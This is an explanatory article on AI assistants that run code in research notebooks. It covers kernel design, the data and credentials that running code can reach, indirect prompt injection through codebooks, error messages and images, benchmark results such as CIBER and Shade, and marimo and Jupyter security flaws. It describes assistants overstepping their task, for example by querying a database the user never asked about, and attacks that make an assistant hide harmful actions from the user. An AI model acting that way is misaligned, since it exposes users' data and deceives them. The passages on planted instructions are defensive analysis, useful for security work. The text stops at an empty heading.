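# AI assistants that run code in research notebooks: isolation, data access and safety

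## What it means for an AI assistant to run code in a notebook

Some AI assistants can run programs as well as write text. The assistant's language model writes a short program, usually in Python. Other software runs it and returns the result to the model, which answers from it or writes another program. As of late 2026, these assistants work inside the notebooks where researchers keep and analyse their data. A model that works through a long column of figures in words is slow and can make mistakes, while a one-line program averages fifty thousand rows exactly. But running programs also turns the model's text into actions on a real computer, and those actions can reach any files, passwords and networks that the computer can reach.

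### Two kinds of notebook

The word "notebook" covers two products with separate histories. One is the computational notebook, a document that mixes text, code and results and lets a user run the code piece by piece. The idea comes from literate programming, Donald Knuth's proposal to interleave code with prose that explains it. Mathematics programs such as Mathcad and Mathematica brought something similar to scientists in the late 1980s. Jupyter, which is free and open-source, is now the most widely used. Google's Colab runs similar notebooks on Google's own machines, and marimo is a newer alternative for Python. *Characterising Bugs in Jupyter Platform* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 2.5 million repositories of Jupyter notebooks in September 2018, about ten times the 2015 figure.

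A document notebook is a collection of uploaded sources that a user questions through an assistant. The best-known is Google's NotebookLM, which began in 2023 as an experiment under the name Project Tailwind. Assistants of this type generally work by retrieval-augmented generation: the software searches the user's sources for passages that bear on a question, places those passages in the model's input next to the question, and the model writes an answer from them. An assistant that does only this can misquote or mislead, but it cannot execute anything. (It can still leak, as NotebookLM did before it ran any code.)

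*Do better research with NotebookLM* (Wuellner and Bin Shafqat, 2026) announced on 8 June 2026 that every notebook in Google's NotebookLM now came with a "secure cloud computer" on which the assistant could write and run code. The release also added more than 100 software skills and a newer model, Gemini 3.5. The assistant could now produce charts, spreadsheets, slide decks, structured data files and PDF reports. In one of the announcement's examples, an analyst has data from several countries in conflicting formats, and the assistant searches the web for context, writes the analysis code and puts the results in an illustrated report. In another, a gym owner compares raw sales figures with advertising spend. In Google's own side-by-side comparisons, the new system beat the old one a little over 65% of the time on average, and 69.9% of the time on large documents. Because the model changed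 too, those figures do not show how much of the gain came from running code.

Google widened access to code execution in stages. At launch, the feature was available to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive personal plan, and to some business customers. On 16 July, Woodward (2026), in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, announced the new name, said more than 30 million people and over 600,000 organisations used the product, and promised code execution on the cheaper Pro plan within weeks. The Next Web's *Google renames NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook and expands code execution* reported that the cloud computer runs Python scripts inside a container, and that Google had not yet said whether free users would get code execution. Free users probably have it now. In August, AlternativeTo's *Gemini Notebook rolls out upgraded experience to all users* (2026) relayed a post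 from the product's account that the "upgraded" version had reached everyone, with mobile to follow. The post does not mention code execution, but Google's *Learn about Gemini Notebook’s plans* does not list it among the features that cost extra.

In November, Gemini Notebook gained the ability to turn a notebook's sources into interactive sites such as project trackers and dashboards (Aranguren, 2026, *Transform notes, research, and sources into interactive sites with Gemini Notebook*). The same month, Google's *Gemini Notebook API* described a public preview, open only to personal accounts, of an interface that lets outside programs create notebooks and add sources. The preview includes a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. A coding agent on a laptop can therefore connect to a document notebook in Google's cloud.

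Computational notebooks, in turn, have added AI assistants. Google Cloud's *Chat about your notebook with Gemini* describes a chat panel in Colab Enterprise, the version of Colab for organisations. In its simplest use, Gemini replies with a code snippet, which the user reads, copies into the notebook and runs. With a code-running assistant, the model writes code, has it executed, reads the result and continues, perhaps many times before the user looks again.

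When an assistant runs code, the user of a document notebook has to check some answers differently. Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook* explains that a user can hover over a citation to see the full quotation. A number that a program computed has no passage to quote, so the user has to open the assistant's record of its steps and follow the code, or redo the calculation.

### How a Jupyter notebook runs code

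Jupyter has four parts, as Tang and colleagues describe. The user works in a web browser. The notebook document is an .ipynb file that stores text and code as a sequence of cells. A notebook server takes requests from the browser. The kernel is the process that runs the code and keeps its variables in memory. It is unrelated to the operating-system kernel, the core of Linux or Windows. The usual kernel runs Python, but there are others for R, Julia and other languages.

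When the user runs a cell, the browser sends its code to the server, which passes it to the kernel over a messaging channel. The kernel executes the code, and the result returns by the same route and appears under the cell. This often takes a fraction of a second.

Three features of this design matter for safety. First, the kernel persists between cells, so a table loaded at nine in the morning is still in memory at noon, even if the user has since deleted the cell that loaded it. The kernel also normally keeps running after the browser tab closes. Second, cells can run in any order, so the page may not match what is in the kernel's memory. Third, the browser may be on a laptop while the server and kernel run elsewhere, such as in a university cluster or a company's data centre. What the code can access depends on where the kernel runs and under whose account, and very little on where the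 user is.

### One cycle of writing, running and reading

Suppose a researcher is studying hospital readmissions. Her notebook holds a 10 MB table of patient records and a codebook from a collaborator that explains the table's columns. It also has a key to the hospital's database, which she stores in an environment variable (a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts) to keep it out of code that others may read. She asks the assistant whether patients on two treatments return to hospital at different rates.

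1. The application around the model assembles the model's input. This contains the developer's instructions, the researcher's question, some of the notebook's contents, and a description of the tools available, one of which runs Python.
2. The model generates text. This first text contains no answer, only a request to run a few lines of code that load the table and print its column names and first five rows.
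3. The application detects the request, extracts the code and sends it to the notebook server. Some products pause here and ask the user to approve.
4. The server passes the code to the kernel, which executes it. The whole table is now in the kernel's memory, but the output is only what the code printed.
5. The output returns to the application, which adds it to the model's input.
6. The model generates again, this time with the column names in view. One column holds only the values 1 and 2, so the next program opens the codebook and prints the passage on that column. A later one computes the two readmission rates. If a program fails, the error message comes back by the same path and the model writes a corrected version.
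7. The loop ends when the model's text contains an answer and no further code.

The model only produces text, and the application acts on some of it. A developer can therefore add a check between the second and third steps, or a barrier around the fourth, without changing the model.

The cycle also tends to send the model only a small part of the data. Ten megabytes of plain text is about 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, at the common rule of thumb of four characters per token. A program can load that file almost at once and print a dozen lines, so there is little reason to put the whole file through the model. The assistant may therefore analyse fifty thousand patients while the model receives the records of only five. The records of those five real patients have still gone to wherever the model runs. If the kernel is on the researcher's laptop and the model is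 in a company's cloud, patient data left the laptop in step 5 as part of normal operation, without any attack or mistake.

Step 6 poses a different problem because the codebook's text enters the same input as the researcher's question. Developers can mark which text came from the user and which came from a file, and can train models to respect those marks, but the model still processes all of it as one sequence. The model may therefore treat a sentence in the codebook as an instruction, not just as information about columns.

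### A hosted kernel: ChatGPT's interpreter in 2024

Outsiders mostly have to infer how commercial services arrange these parts. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, research for the security company Trend Micro that included tests in 2024, Park pieced together the design of ChatGPT's Data Analyst, formerly Code Interpreter. Park obtained a list of the processes in ChatGPT's code environment through an ordinary conversation. One of them was a web server, and Park worked out the rest of the design from the functions it offered.

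When a conversation needed to run code or take in a file, a container started. A container is a set of processes with its own file system, isolated from other processes on the same machine. This container ran Debian, a common version of Linux. Inside it, a web server exchanged messages with OpenAI's own systems. The server received Python code and the user's files, and returned the results and any files the code had made. A Jupyter kernel executed the code. Uploaded and generated files went into a single folder by default.

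ChatGPT ran code in the same kind of process that runs a scientist's notebook, although users saw no cells and no .ipynb file. The process kept its state from one piece of code to the next, as a notebook does. A session could last several hours, and when it ended, the service reset the environment and stopped anything still running there. Park also describes a lighter design, used by ChatGPT's Canvas feature, that runs code inside the user's own browser through WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers execute programs with restricted access to files.

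This reconstruction was made from outside OpenAI and is old by the standards of the field, and the company may have rebuilt the system since. It still shows how many separate programs handle a file before an answer appears. In June 2024 Park found that a spreadsheet with a certain kind of link in it caused an error in the kernel, which the web server then failed to handle properly. OpenAI had fixed the fault by December. The weakness was in the software around the code, which had not checked its input, and the container worked as intended throughout.

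### What the running code can reach

Code in a kernel has the permissions of the account that runs the kernel. On a laptop, that is usually the researcher's own account, so the code can open nearly everything she can.

| Resource | How code reaches it | In the researcher's case |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Opens any file that the account may open | The patient table, the codebook, and her other projects |
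| Variables in memory | Reads whatever earlier cells left in the kernel | An earlier copy of the table that still has patients' names |
| Environment variables | Looks them up by name, or lists them all | The database key |
| Other credentials | Reads saved tokens, or uses a login the machine already holds | Her access to the university's cloud storage |
| Databases | Connects over the network with a credential | The hospital database from which the table is an extract |
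| Network | Sends requests to any address the machine can reach | Public websites and the hospital's internal servers |

A credential is a key, token or password that grants access to a service, so it can expose far more data than the notebook contains. The table in the notebook is 10 MB, but the database behind the key may hold every patient the hospital has treated. If the key permits changes as well as reading, code that finds it can alter those records. Storing the key in an environment variable keeps it out of the document, which helps when the researcher shares the notebook with a colleague. It does not protect the key from code that runs in the kernel, because the variable is meant to make the key available to that code.

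The kernel runs code with the same rights whether it comes from the researcher, the model, or a stranger's file that the researcher has opened.

The usual way to shrink the list is to run the code in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the code can reach. A hosted service has an advantage over a laptop because its container starts nearly empty. In Gemini Notebook, the researcher would upload the table and the codebook as sources, but not the database key, unless she pasted it into a file or the chat. What else "secure" covers depends on the product and its published terms.

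A hosted notebook can still hold many sources, from 50 on Google's free tier to 600 on its largest plan. Files from Google Drive, the company's file storage service, also synchronise automatically once a user adds them to a notebook, according to Google's *Turn Gemini Notebook on or off for users*. If the codebook is a shared Drive file, a sentence that the collaborator or anyone else with editing rights adds next month will reach the notebook without the researcher uploading anything.

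Google also promises not to train Gemini Notebook on users' data unless they send feedback, and it exempts work and school accounts from human review. A researcher who has to protect patient records needs these commitments, but they cover only what Google does with the records, not what a program inside the notebook does with them.

### Where harm can come from

Hostile text is the danger specific to language models. The codebook could contain a sentence addressed to the assistant, such as a false note that the analysis requires sending the table to an outside address. If the model follows that sentence as an instruction, it is a prompt injection. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text arrives in a file, web page or tool result. Someone other than the collaborator may have added the sentence, since many people handle codebooks and assemble them from other documents.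 An injected sentence can distort the assistant's answer or leak data through any channel the chat display leaves open, even if the assistant can't run code. If it can, the sentence may also cause it to run a program in the same environment as the patient table and the key.

Hostile notebooks and exposed servers were security risks before AI assistants existed. A notebook file is partly a program, so opening or running one from an unknown sender carries some of the risk of any downloaded software. A notebook server accepts code and has it executed, so if it listens on a network without proper authentication, a stranger can use the kernel much as the researcher does. An assistant increases these risks when it opens files on the user's behalf, or when its convenience leads people to keep more data and credentials where the kernel can access them.

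An AI assistant can do damage even without an attacker. If a researcher asks it to clean the patient table, it might overwrite the only copy. It might drop every row with a missing value and report a readmission rate for the healthier patients who remain. If the table lacks a column it needs, it might find the database key and query the hospital's records directly, which the researcher never asked for and her ethics approval may not allow. Each of these is a plausible way to complete the task as she worded it. Google calls the new functions of Gemini Notebook experimental and warns users: "Your supervision is important to help prevent unintended and potentially harmful actions."

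## How text in a data file can become code that runs

A sentence in the collaborator's codebook can become running code, because the assistant's model reads it before writing the next program, and the kernel runs whatever the model writes. This can happen even though the codebook contains no program, would pass a virus scan, and does nothing when opened in a text editor.

### Why a model has no firm line between data and instructions

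Databases once had a similar weakness. Many websites built their database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could run a command on the database by typing it into the box for a name. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

A language model has no such second channel, because it computes each new token from everything in its input. Marking the text that came from a file, and training the model to respect the marks, only lowers the probability that it follows a planted instruction, whereas the database fix removed the possibility. (Some newer defences track where each piece of data came from, outside the model.)

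Developers also can't train the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because a codebook consists largely of instructions, such as "Treat 99 as missing," "Count a stay of under 24 hours as a visit," or "Leave out the clinic that changed its forms in March." The researcher wants the assistant to follow these without being told to. A hostile instruction can have the same grammar and tone, so the model has to guess whether she would approve of it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text aimed at AI systems on the code-sharing site GitHub, reports the same trade-off. Stripping hidden comments before the model read a page removed the threat entirely, but also removed every legitimate hidden instruction.

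The problem has been publicly known since 2023. *SkillShield* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with the first systematic account, which showed that hostile outside content could make real applications extract data or execute unauthorised commands. A successful injection can do more harm through a coding agent, because it can delete files or install a backdoor.

### From the codebook to the kernel

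Suppose someone has added a sentence to the codebook's passage on the treatment column, describing an extra step as part of the hospital's standard data preparation. After the researcher uploads the file and asks her question, the sentence can't affect anything until the assistant opens the codebook to find out what 1 and 2 mean. The printed passage then enters the model's input, with the hostile sentence a line or two from the explanation the model needs.

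The model then writes the next program. Without the added sentence, it would most likely write one that groups the patients by treatment and counts readmissions. The sentence makes it more likely that the program will also perform the extra step. If it does, the application passes it to the kernel like the earlier ones, and the kernel runs it under the researcher's account. The program is ordinary Python, and nothing in it shows that three of its lines were prompted by text in the data file.

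The extra step could be anything the account allows, such as opening the older copy of the table that has patients' names, or looking up the database key. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* gives the name "return-to-tool" to injections that make an agent turn its authorised tools against the person it works for. Access controls don't stop this, since the account really does have permission. (Theft also needs private data within reach and a route out of the environment.)

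Some injections would corrupt the analysis itself. For example, text in a data file could falsely say that patients over 80 are duplicate entries. An assistant that acted on it would remove those patients from the table and change the readmission rates, without any unusual file access or network traffic that a monitor could detect.

The researcher may see none of it, because the assistant's final message can report two readmission rates and leave out the rest. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public attack competition they built around this kind of concealment. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and also concealed it from the user in its final message. Most products keep a log of the steps, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people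 to inspect effectively.

### Other ways in

Any text that reaches the model's input can have the same effect as the codebook sentence. Column names and the first few rows usually reach it first. A free-text column of patient comments or survey answers contains sentences written by people the researcher has never met.

Published studies do not seem to have tested column names separately. In the closest case, the security vendor Reco planted a fake routing note in a record that would be read by a sales agent running Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's 2026 model. The developer's instructions told the model to treat such fields as data and never follow instructions in them, but it still looked up another company's deals, which the user had not asked about. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that an explicit warning in the model's instructions can fail.

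Instructions can also reach the model through stored output and error messages. A colleague's notebook may have results saved under its cells, and an assistant that reads the notebook may read those too. Error messages often quote the value that caused the failure, so an odd entry in the table can reach the model that way. An instruction in an error message looks natural because the model is reading the message to decide what to change in the code. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a test of coding agents that control robots, the agents acted on instructions planted in the output of device drivers as well as in emails.

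An assistant that searches the web for background, as Gemini Notebook's does, can encounter planted instructions because anyone can publish a web page. Images can also carry instructions, since models that accept pictures process them together with the text and can follow words in a scanned form or chart as they would typed ones. A filter that searches files for suspicious phrases would miss words that exist only as pixels. Trend Micro's researchers demonstrated that an image could trigger Python execution, but this doesn't establish how often the method works on current models.

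The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on where the agent reads the injected text. *LivePI* (2026) tested attacks in several kinds of material. Injections in group chats succeeded against every model tested, while those in emails worked in 2% to 20% of cases. Injections in Gists, short text files shared on GitHub, never worked against four models but worked 20% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A good result on emails is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist injections in column names or error messages.

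The user's request also affects how often an attack succeeds. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) gave coding agents poisoned software projects and varied the user's request. In all four combinations of agent and model, attacks succeeded most often, and the agents warned the user least often, when the user asked them to run the project's tests. Asking a notebook assistant to run every cell and fix what breaks is similar, because the user has already asked for execution and the assistant has little reason to stop and read first.

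### CIBER: 57,000 attacks on two code interpreters

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) is the largest test specifically of assistants of this kind. Ba, Li and Li attacked two open-source code-running assistants, which they call code interpreters. OpenInterpreter gives the model direct, unfiltered access to the computer's command line, so safety depends on the model refusing. OpenCodeInterpreter parses each program, rejects any that contain forbidden constructs, and runs the rest in a sandbox.

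Ba and colleagues tested six models. They ran GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini on OpenInterpreter, and three small models built for OpenCodeInterpreter on that interpreter. They also ran GPT-3.5-Turbo on OpenCodeInterpreter, which gave them one comparison where only the interpreter changed. The attacks covered 25 risky scenarios, from reading sensitive files to damaging the operating system, with 30 test cases for each combination of scenario, model, attack type and wording.

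Many earlier tests judged an attack by what the model wrote, which can mislead because an assistant may apologise, decline and run the code anyway. Ba and colleagues ran everything in containers, which they then inspected. They compared files with their earlier checksums (short codes that change when a file changes), compared settings with backups, and listed the running processes. If the environment had changed in the intended way, they counted the attack as a success, whatever the assistant wrote. If the assistant complied but nothing changed, they counted it as an attempt. It is less clear how these checks would detect a program that only reads a file, since reading doesn't change it.

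Each attack came in three forms: a plain request, a step-by-step description of a program in English, and the code itself. The table gives the attack success rate across the six models, which is the share of attacks that achieved their harmful effect.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Description of code | Natural language | Code snippet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user's message | 75.5% | 59.0% | 54.1% |
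| Indirect injection | The model's code or its output | 75.9% | 71.7% | 64.2% |
| Memory poisoning | A fake history in which the assistant complied and earned praise | 75.4% | 74.4% | 61.0% |
| Backdoor | A hidden rule in the developer's instructions, set off by a trigger word | 23.3% | 17.4% | 14.4% |
| Average | | 62.5% | 55.6% | 48.4% |

Descriptions of code worked best in every row. Ba and colleagues attribute this to disguise, since a description contains no code for a syntax filter to catch and reads like a normal programming task. Their refusal figures support only part of that explanation. The assistants safely rejected 8.4% of descriptions and 14.0% of snippets, a gap of 5.6 points, but the gap in success was 14.1 points. The other 8.5 points come from runs in which the assistant complied but nothing changed, either because a filter blocked the code or because the code didn't work.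 A step-by-step description is also a good specification, so it may produce working programs more often. Either way, the result weakens the case for protecting a notebook by scanning data files for code, because step-by-step prose looks normal in a codebook.

The interpreters also tended to block commands that plainly damaged the operating system but let through attempts to read sensitive files, which look like everyday work. In the hospital example, the most damaging first step would be to read a table, which is part of the assistant's normal work.

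### What CIBER's indirect attack measures

A sentence planted in a codebook becomes running code only if the model reads it, follows it and writes the code. CIBER's indirect attack works this way only on OpenInterpreter, where the testers put hostile text into the results of an earlier run. With plain-language wording, the attack succeeded there 65.5% of the time. OpenCodeInterpreter runs the model's code automatically, so the testers replaced the code the model had written with the attack.

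That attack succeeded 76.5% of the time, but the model had no chance to refuse. The figure measures how often the interpreter's filter and sandbox let a harmful program take effect, not whether anyone could have persuaded the model to write that program. Someone who can edit only a codebook can't swap out the model's code. They also can't rewrite the conversation history or the developer's instructions, which rules out memory poisoning and the backdoor.

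The direct attacks are a flawed measure of danger for a different reason. In one scenario, the prompt tells the assistant to list the files in a folder and print their paths. A user may have a legitimate reason to request this, and a good assistant would comply, so some of the measured "success" shows only that the assistant follows ordinary instructions.

Switching from OpenInterpreter to OpenCodeInterpreter, with GPT-3.5-Turbo on both, lowered the overall attack success rate only from 63.2% to 60.0%, a smaller drop than OpenCodeInterpreter's design might suggest. Memory poisoning became much less effective, but the backdoor attack worked more often. The choice of model mattered more. On OpenInterpreter, attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o (69.3%) than against the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. With GPT-5-mini, the rate fell to 48.0%, mostly because the model refused more often.

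GPT-5-mini was the newest model in the study, and laboratories have released several generations of models since. Ba and colleagues also did not test hosted products such as ChatGPT or Gemini Notebook, whose developers can add their own checks and barriers. CIBER's percentages are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a commercial notebook in December 2026.

### Whether better models solve the problem

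On some 2026 tests, the problem looks close to solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the company's browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model, for Claude Fable 5.1. It includes results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from its public competitions. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases, and in 0.3% of cases in coding. The best model from any other company stood at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. (Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed in November.)

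Attack success rates are also low for OpenAI's model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attempts. Indirect attacks, through material such as uploaded files and tool responses, succeeded 3.77% of the time. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's because the laboratories use different attacks and measures, as VentureBeat found when it compared four of them in June.

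*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* collected 43 prompt injections that people had planted on GitHub and tested them on five current models, using simulated tools and one response per model for each injection. Four of the models never followed the injected instructions.

Most of these tests use existing attacks, but a real attacker can write new ones. The Decoder reported that 2.0% of Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against Opus 5 after 15 tries. By September, with hundreds of new attacks and some changes to the setup, the figure for the same model was 4.8%.

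Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on the same scenarios against newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario. The September system card reports results for two versions of Shade. The last column shows results with an added check that inspects incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

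| Model, with extended reasoning | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with the extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

These are shares of all attempts. Counted by scenario, the stronger attacker got through to Fable 5.1 at least once in 38 of the 40, and in 36 with the extra check. In June, Digital Applied (2026) had repeated a figure of 0.41% for Fable 5 from an earlier system card, based on an adaptive coding test with 200 attempts per scenario. Three months later the figure for Fable 5 was 86.87%. Anthropic had changed both the setup and the attacker, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but anyone who chose Fable 5 because of the first would have been badly misled.

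When Anthropic's cybersecurity filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened with about 64% of requests in this test, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 may be very robust, but the attacks most likely to work may also be the ones most likely to set off the filter, in which case Fable 5.1 never received them. The distinction hardly matters to the user, since the product as a whole ran the attacker's code.

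Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model", which is fair because real attackers usually don't know the exact task, and repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. Dziemian and colleagues express the same reservation about their competition, since participants could see the conversation they were attacking. In that competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model.

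However, a planted sentence that rarely works on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed eventually, because every project that uses the codebook and every new session on the same file is another attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an older Gray Swan benchmark. The success rate was 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. Evidently, some targets resist repeated attempts while others fail early.

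More capable models are not reliably more robust either. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* tested models from OpenAI's GPT-6 family and found that indirect injections succeeded 82% to 91% of the time. When GPT-6 Astra reasoned for longer, the success rate across all types of attack rose from 72% to 94%. The exact rates deserve little weight, because the tests involved robots rather than notebooks and, judging by the percentages, only about eleven injection cases per setting. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a model is safe just because it is newer.

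Better models seem to stop most of the prompt injections now in circulation, which gives substantial protection to researchers whom nobody is targeting. They protect much less well against an attacker who wants a particular hospital's records and can practise on the same product. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Products also don't always run the strongest model. Small, fast models are the natural choice for jobs that run constantly in the background, and the only model that followed the instructions in the GitHub attacks, in about one case in five, was small and fast.

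## Attacks through the notebook file and the notebook server

Even if a model resisted every prompt injection, the researcher would still be open to an older kind of attack. These attacks exploit notebook software that accepts a file's settings or a stranger's connection without a proper check. Whether they work depends mainly on the software's version and how it is set up.

### Program and settings in one file

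A notebook emailed by a collaborator can contain settings that the notebook software reads, in addition to the text and code the researcher expects. In marimo, a notebook is an ordinary Python file, with its settings in a block of specially marked comments at the top.

The block lets an author list the packages a notebook requires, because code that worked with one version of a library may fail with the next. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (Jiang, Pressato and colleagues, 2025) found that incorrect configuration, including missing version numbers, was among the most common causes of bugs in notebooks. With the packages listed, a notebook that needs no other local files can be shared as a single file, as marimo's *Package reproducibility* explains.

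The same block can hold settings for marimo itself. According to marimo's *Configuration*, these override both the project's settings and the user's own. A stranger's file can therefore override the researcher's choice for any setting that marimo accepts from a notebook. This is harmless for a colour theme, but not for a setting that controls where her data is sent or which program starts.

### Three marimo flaws of 2026

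Three flaws made public in 2026 show what can go wrong. A CVE number identifies one publicly known flaw. The severity score, from 0 to 10, reflects how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage it allows, not how many people it has harmed.

| Flaw | What has to happen | Severity | First safe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-39987 | A stranger connects to an editable notebook server | 9.3 (critical) | 0.23.0 |
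| CVE-2026-67618 | The user opens a hostile notebook and sends an AI request | 7.1 (high) | 0.23.15 |
| CVE-2026-75149 | The user opens a hostile notebook for editing | 8.7 (high) | 0.23.15 |

### The unguarded terminal

marimo's editor includes a terminal, a window for typing commands to the computer. The browser talks to the notebook server over several connections, and the others checked the user's login before accepting anything. The terminal connection checked only that the server was in the right mode and that the machine supported terminals, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) in *CVE-2026-39987 Detail* (2026). Anyone who could reach the server could therefore type commands with all the rights of the marimo process. Version 0.23.0 added the missing check.

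marimo turns on a login token by default for editing, so people who put a notebook server online had reason to think they had protected it. marimo's *Security Announcement* warned two groups: those who had put editable notebooks on the public internet with only marimo's built-in login, and those who had opened them to a shared network. A notebook that only the researcher's own laptop could reach was probably safe, as were notebooks published as finished applications.

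The security company Sysdig observed the first attacks through honeypots, decoy servers that it had filled with fake credentials. marimo published its advisory at 21:50 UTC on 8 April, and Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) records the first attack 9 hours and 41 minutes later. The attacker ran a short script to confirm that the flaw worked, then returned to explore the server by hand. In a later session of under three minutes, the attacker copied the fake cloud keys from a settings file and searched for login keys to other machines. No ready-made attack code was public at the time. The flaw also had no CVE number yet, so an organisation that scanned only for flaws with CVE numbers would have missed it.

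Only one internet address attacked the decoys in the first 12 hours, although another 125 probed them. Sysdig set up the decoys after the advisory came out, so earlier attacks elsewhere are possible, and decoys can't show how many real notebooks attackers stole from. Sysdig takes the speed of the attack as a sign that attackers use AI to turn advisories into working attacks. That may be true in general, but this case is poor evidence for it, because the advisory named the unguarded connection, which left little to work out, and Sysdig itself judged the exploration to be manual.

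Sysdig's report gives 0.20.4 as the last vulnerable version of marimo. The project's own policy page, *Security*, lists versions 0.7.10 through 0.22.x as affected by the flaw. A user on version 0.21 who relied on Sysdig's figure would have stayed exposed.

On 23 April the flaw was added to the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, with a deadline of 7 May for fixing it (GCVE, 2026). Attacks continued. In September, The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) reported a new case from Sysdig. The attacker took a cloud key from the notebook's machine, used it to fetch a private login key from the cloud account, and used that to log in to a bastion host, a gateway server that controls access to an internal network. The eight seconds cover only the time from a new connection to the notebook until the login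 to the bastion host. By then the attacker had been at work for about six hours, writing and debugging the script that carried out these steps. Sysdig had also seen AI agents attack notebooks through the same flaw, and this human attacker avoided a trap that had caught all of them.

The official score of 9.3 covers only the machine that runs the notebook, because its rating for harm to other systems is "none". In the hospital example, the score would leave out the patient database that the researcher's key opens.

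### Two flaws that came with the AI features

The terminal flaw would have been just as serious in a notebook program without AI, but the other two flaws depended on AI features. marimo can send requests to a model provider and connect to external tools through MCP. Before version 0.23.15, a notebook file could supply some of the settings for both features.

The NVD's *CVE-2026-67618 Detail* (2026) describes a case in which a hostile notebook set the address for marimo's AI requests, while marimo took the user's API key from an environment variable. The first time the user asked the assistant anything, marimo sent the key to that address, even if no cell had run. The user's question, and any notebook contents sent with it, presumably went there too.

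A better model would not have prevented the theft, since the request went to the attacker's address instead of the provider's. The score of 7.1 again includes no harm to other systems, which is odd because a stolen key is used on another system. Whoever holds it can run up charges on the victim's account. Updating marimo doesn't disable a stolen key, so SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-67618* advises users to replace any AI keys that marimo could access.

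CVE-2026-75149 gave an attacker more, because it let a notebook file run any command. Some MCP tools run as programs on the user's own computer, so an MCP setting can contain a command that starts one. MITRE's *marimo < 0.23.15 Code Injection via MCP Server Configuration* (2026), the official record, reports that marimo ran the command in the notebook's MCP entry as soon as someone opened the file for editing, before any cell ran. This flaw scores 8.7 and the terminal flaw 9.3, and the only difference in the scoring is that here someone has to open a file.

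marimo's policy was, and still is, that "no user code is executed without explicit user action". When it opens a notebook, it reads the cells without executing them. That protection worked as designed, and the attack went around it through the settings. A careful researcher who opened the file in marimo to read every cell before running any would have been too late.

The security researcher Gregory Tan found both flaws. Neither official record mentions a real attack that used them. One change to marimo's code fixed both. marimo already had a filter meant to remove dangerous settings from notebooks, but it missed the ones involved in these flaws. The change repaired the filter and, according to SentinelOne, added an allowlist of the settings a notebook may contain.

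### Jupyter's record

marimo is a small project, but the weaknesses are not peculiar to it. Jiang and colleagues went through about 41,000 code changes in 156 repositories that make up Jupyter's server software, and identified 62 that dealt with security. The largest group, 19 changes, repaired protections that had failed, and 14 of those concerned cross-site request forgery. In that attack, a web page in one browser tab causes the browser to send commands to another site where the user is logged in. It matters even for a notebook server that only the researcher's laptop can reach, because her browser is on that laptop. Another 17 changes dealt with access control, the category of marimo's terminal flaw.

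Jiang and colleagues first picked out candidates by the wording of developers' notes, so they would have missed vaguely described fixes. They also counted fixes rather than attacks. But the 60 CVE reports they collected from 2015 to 2024 show a similar pattern, with most of the severe ones involving web weaknesses or access control.

They found no security problems in notebook documents themselves. This is weak evidence that strangers' notebooks are safe, because the sample came from popular projects on GitHub and from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, where hostile files would be unusual. They also cite a 2024 flaw in JupyterLab, Jupyter's main editor, in which opening a malicious notebook was enough to let an attacker's script run in the user's browser page.

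Some of the changes loosened security on purpose. One suppressed warnings about missing encryption on single-user servers, because encryption is hard for non-specialists to set up. That is reasonable on a laptop, but people copy the same setup to shared machines.

### Notebooks on shared machines

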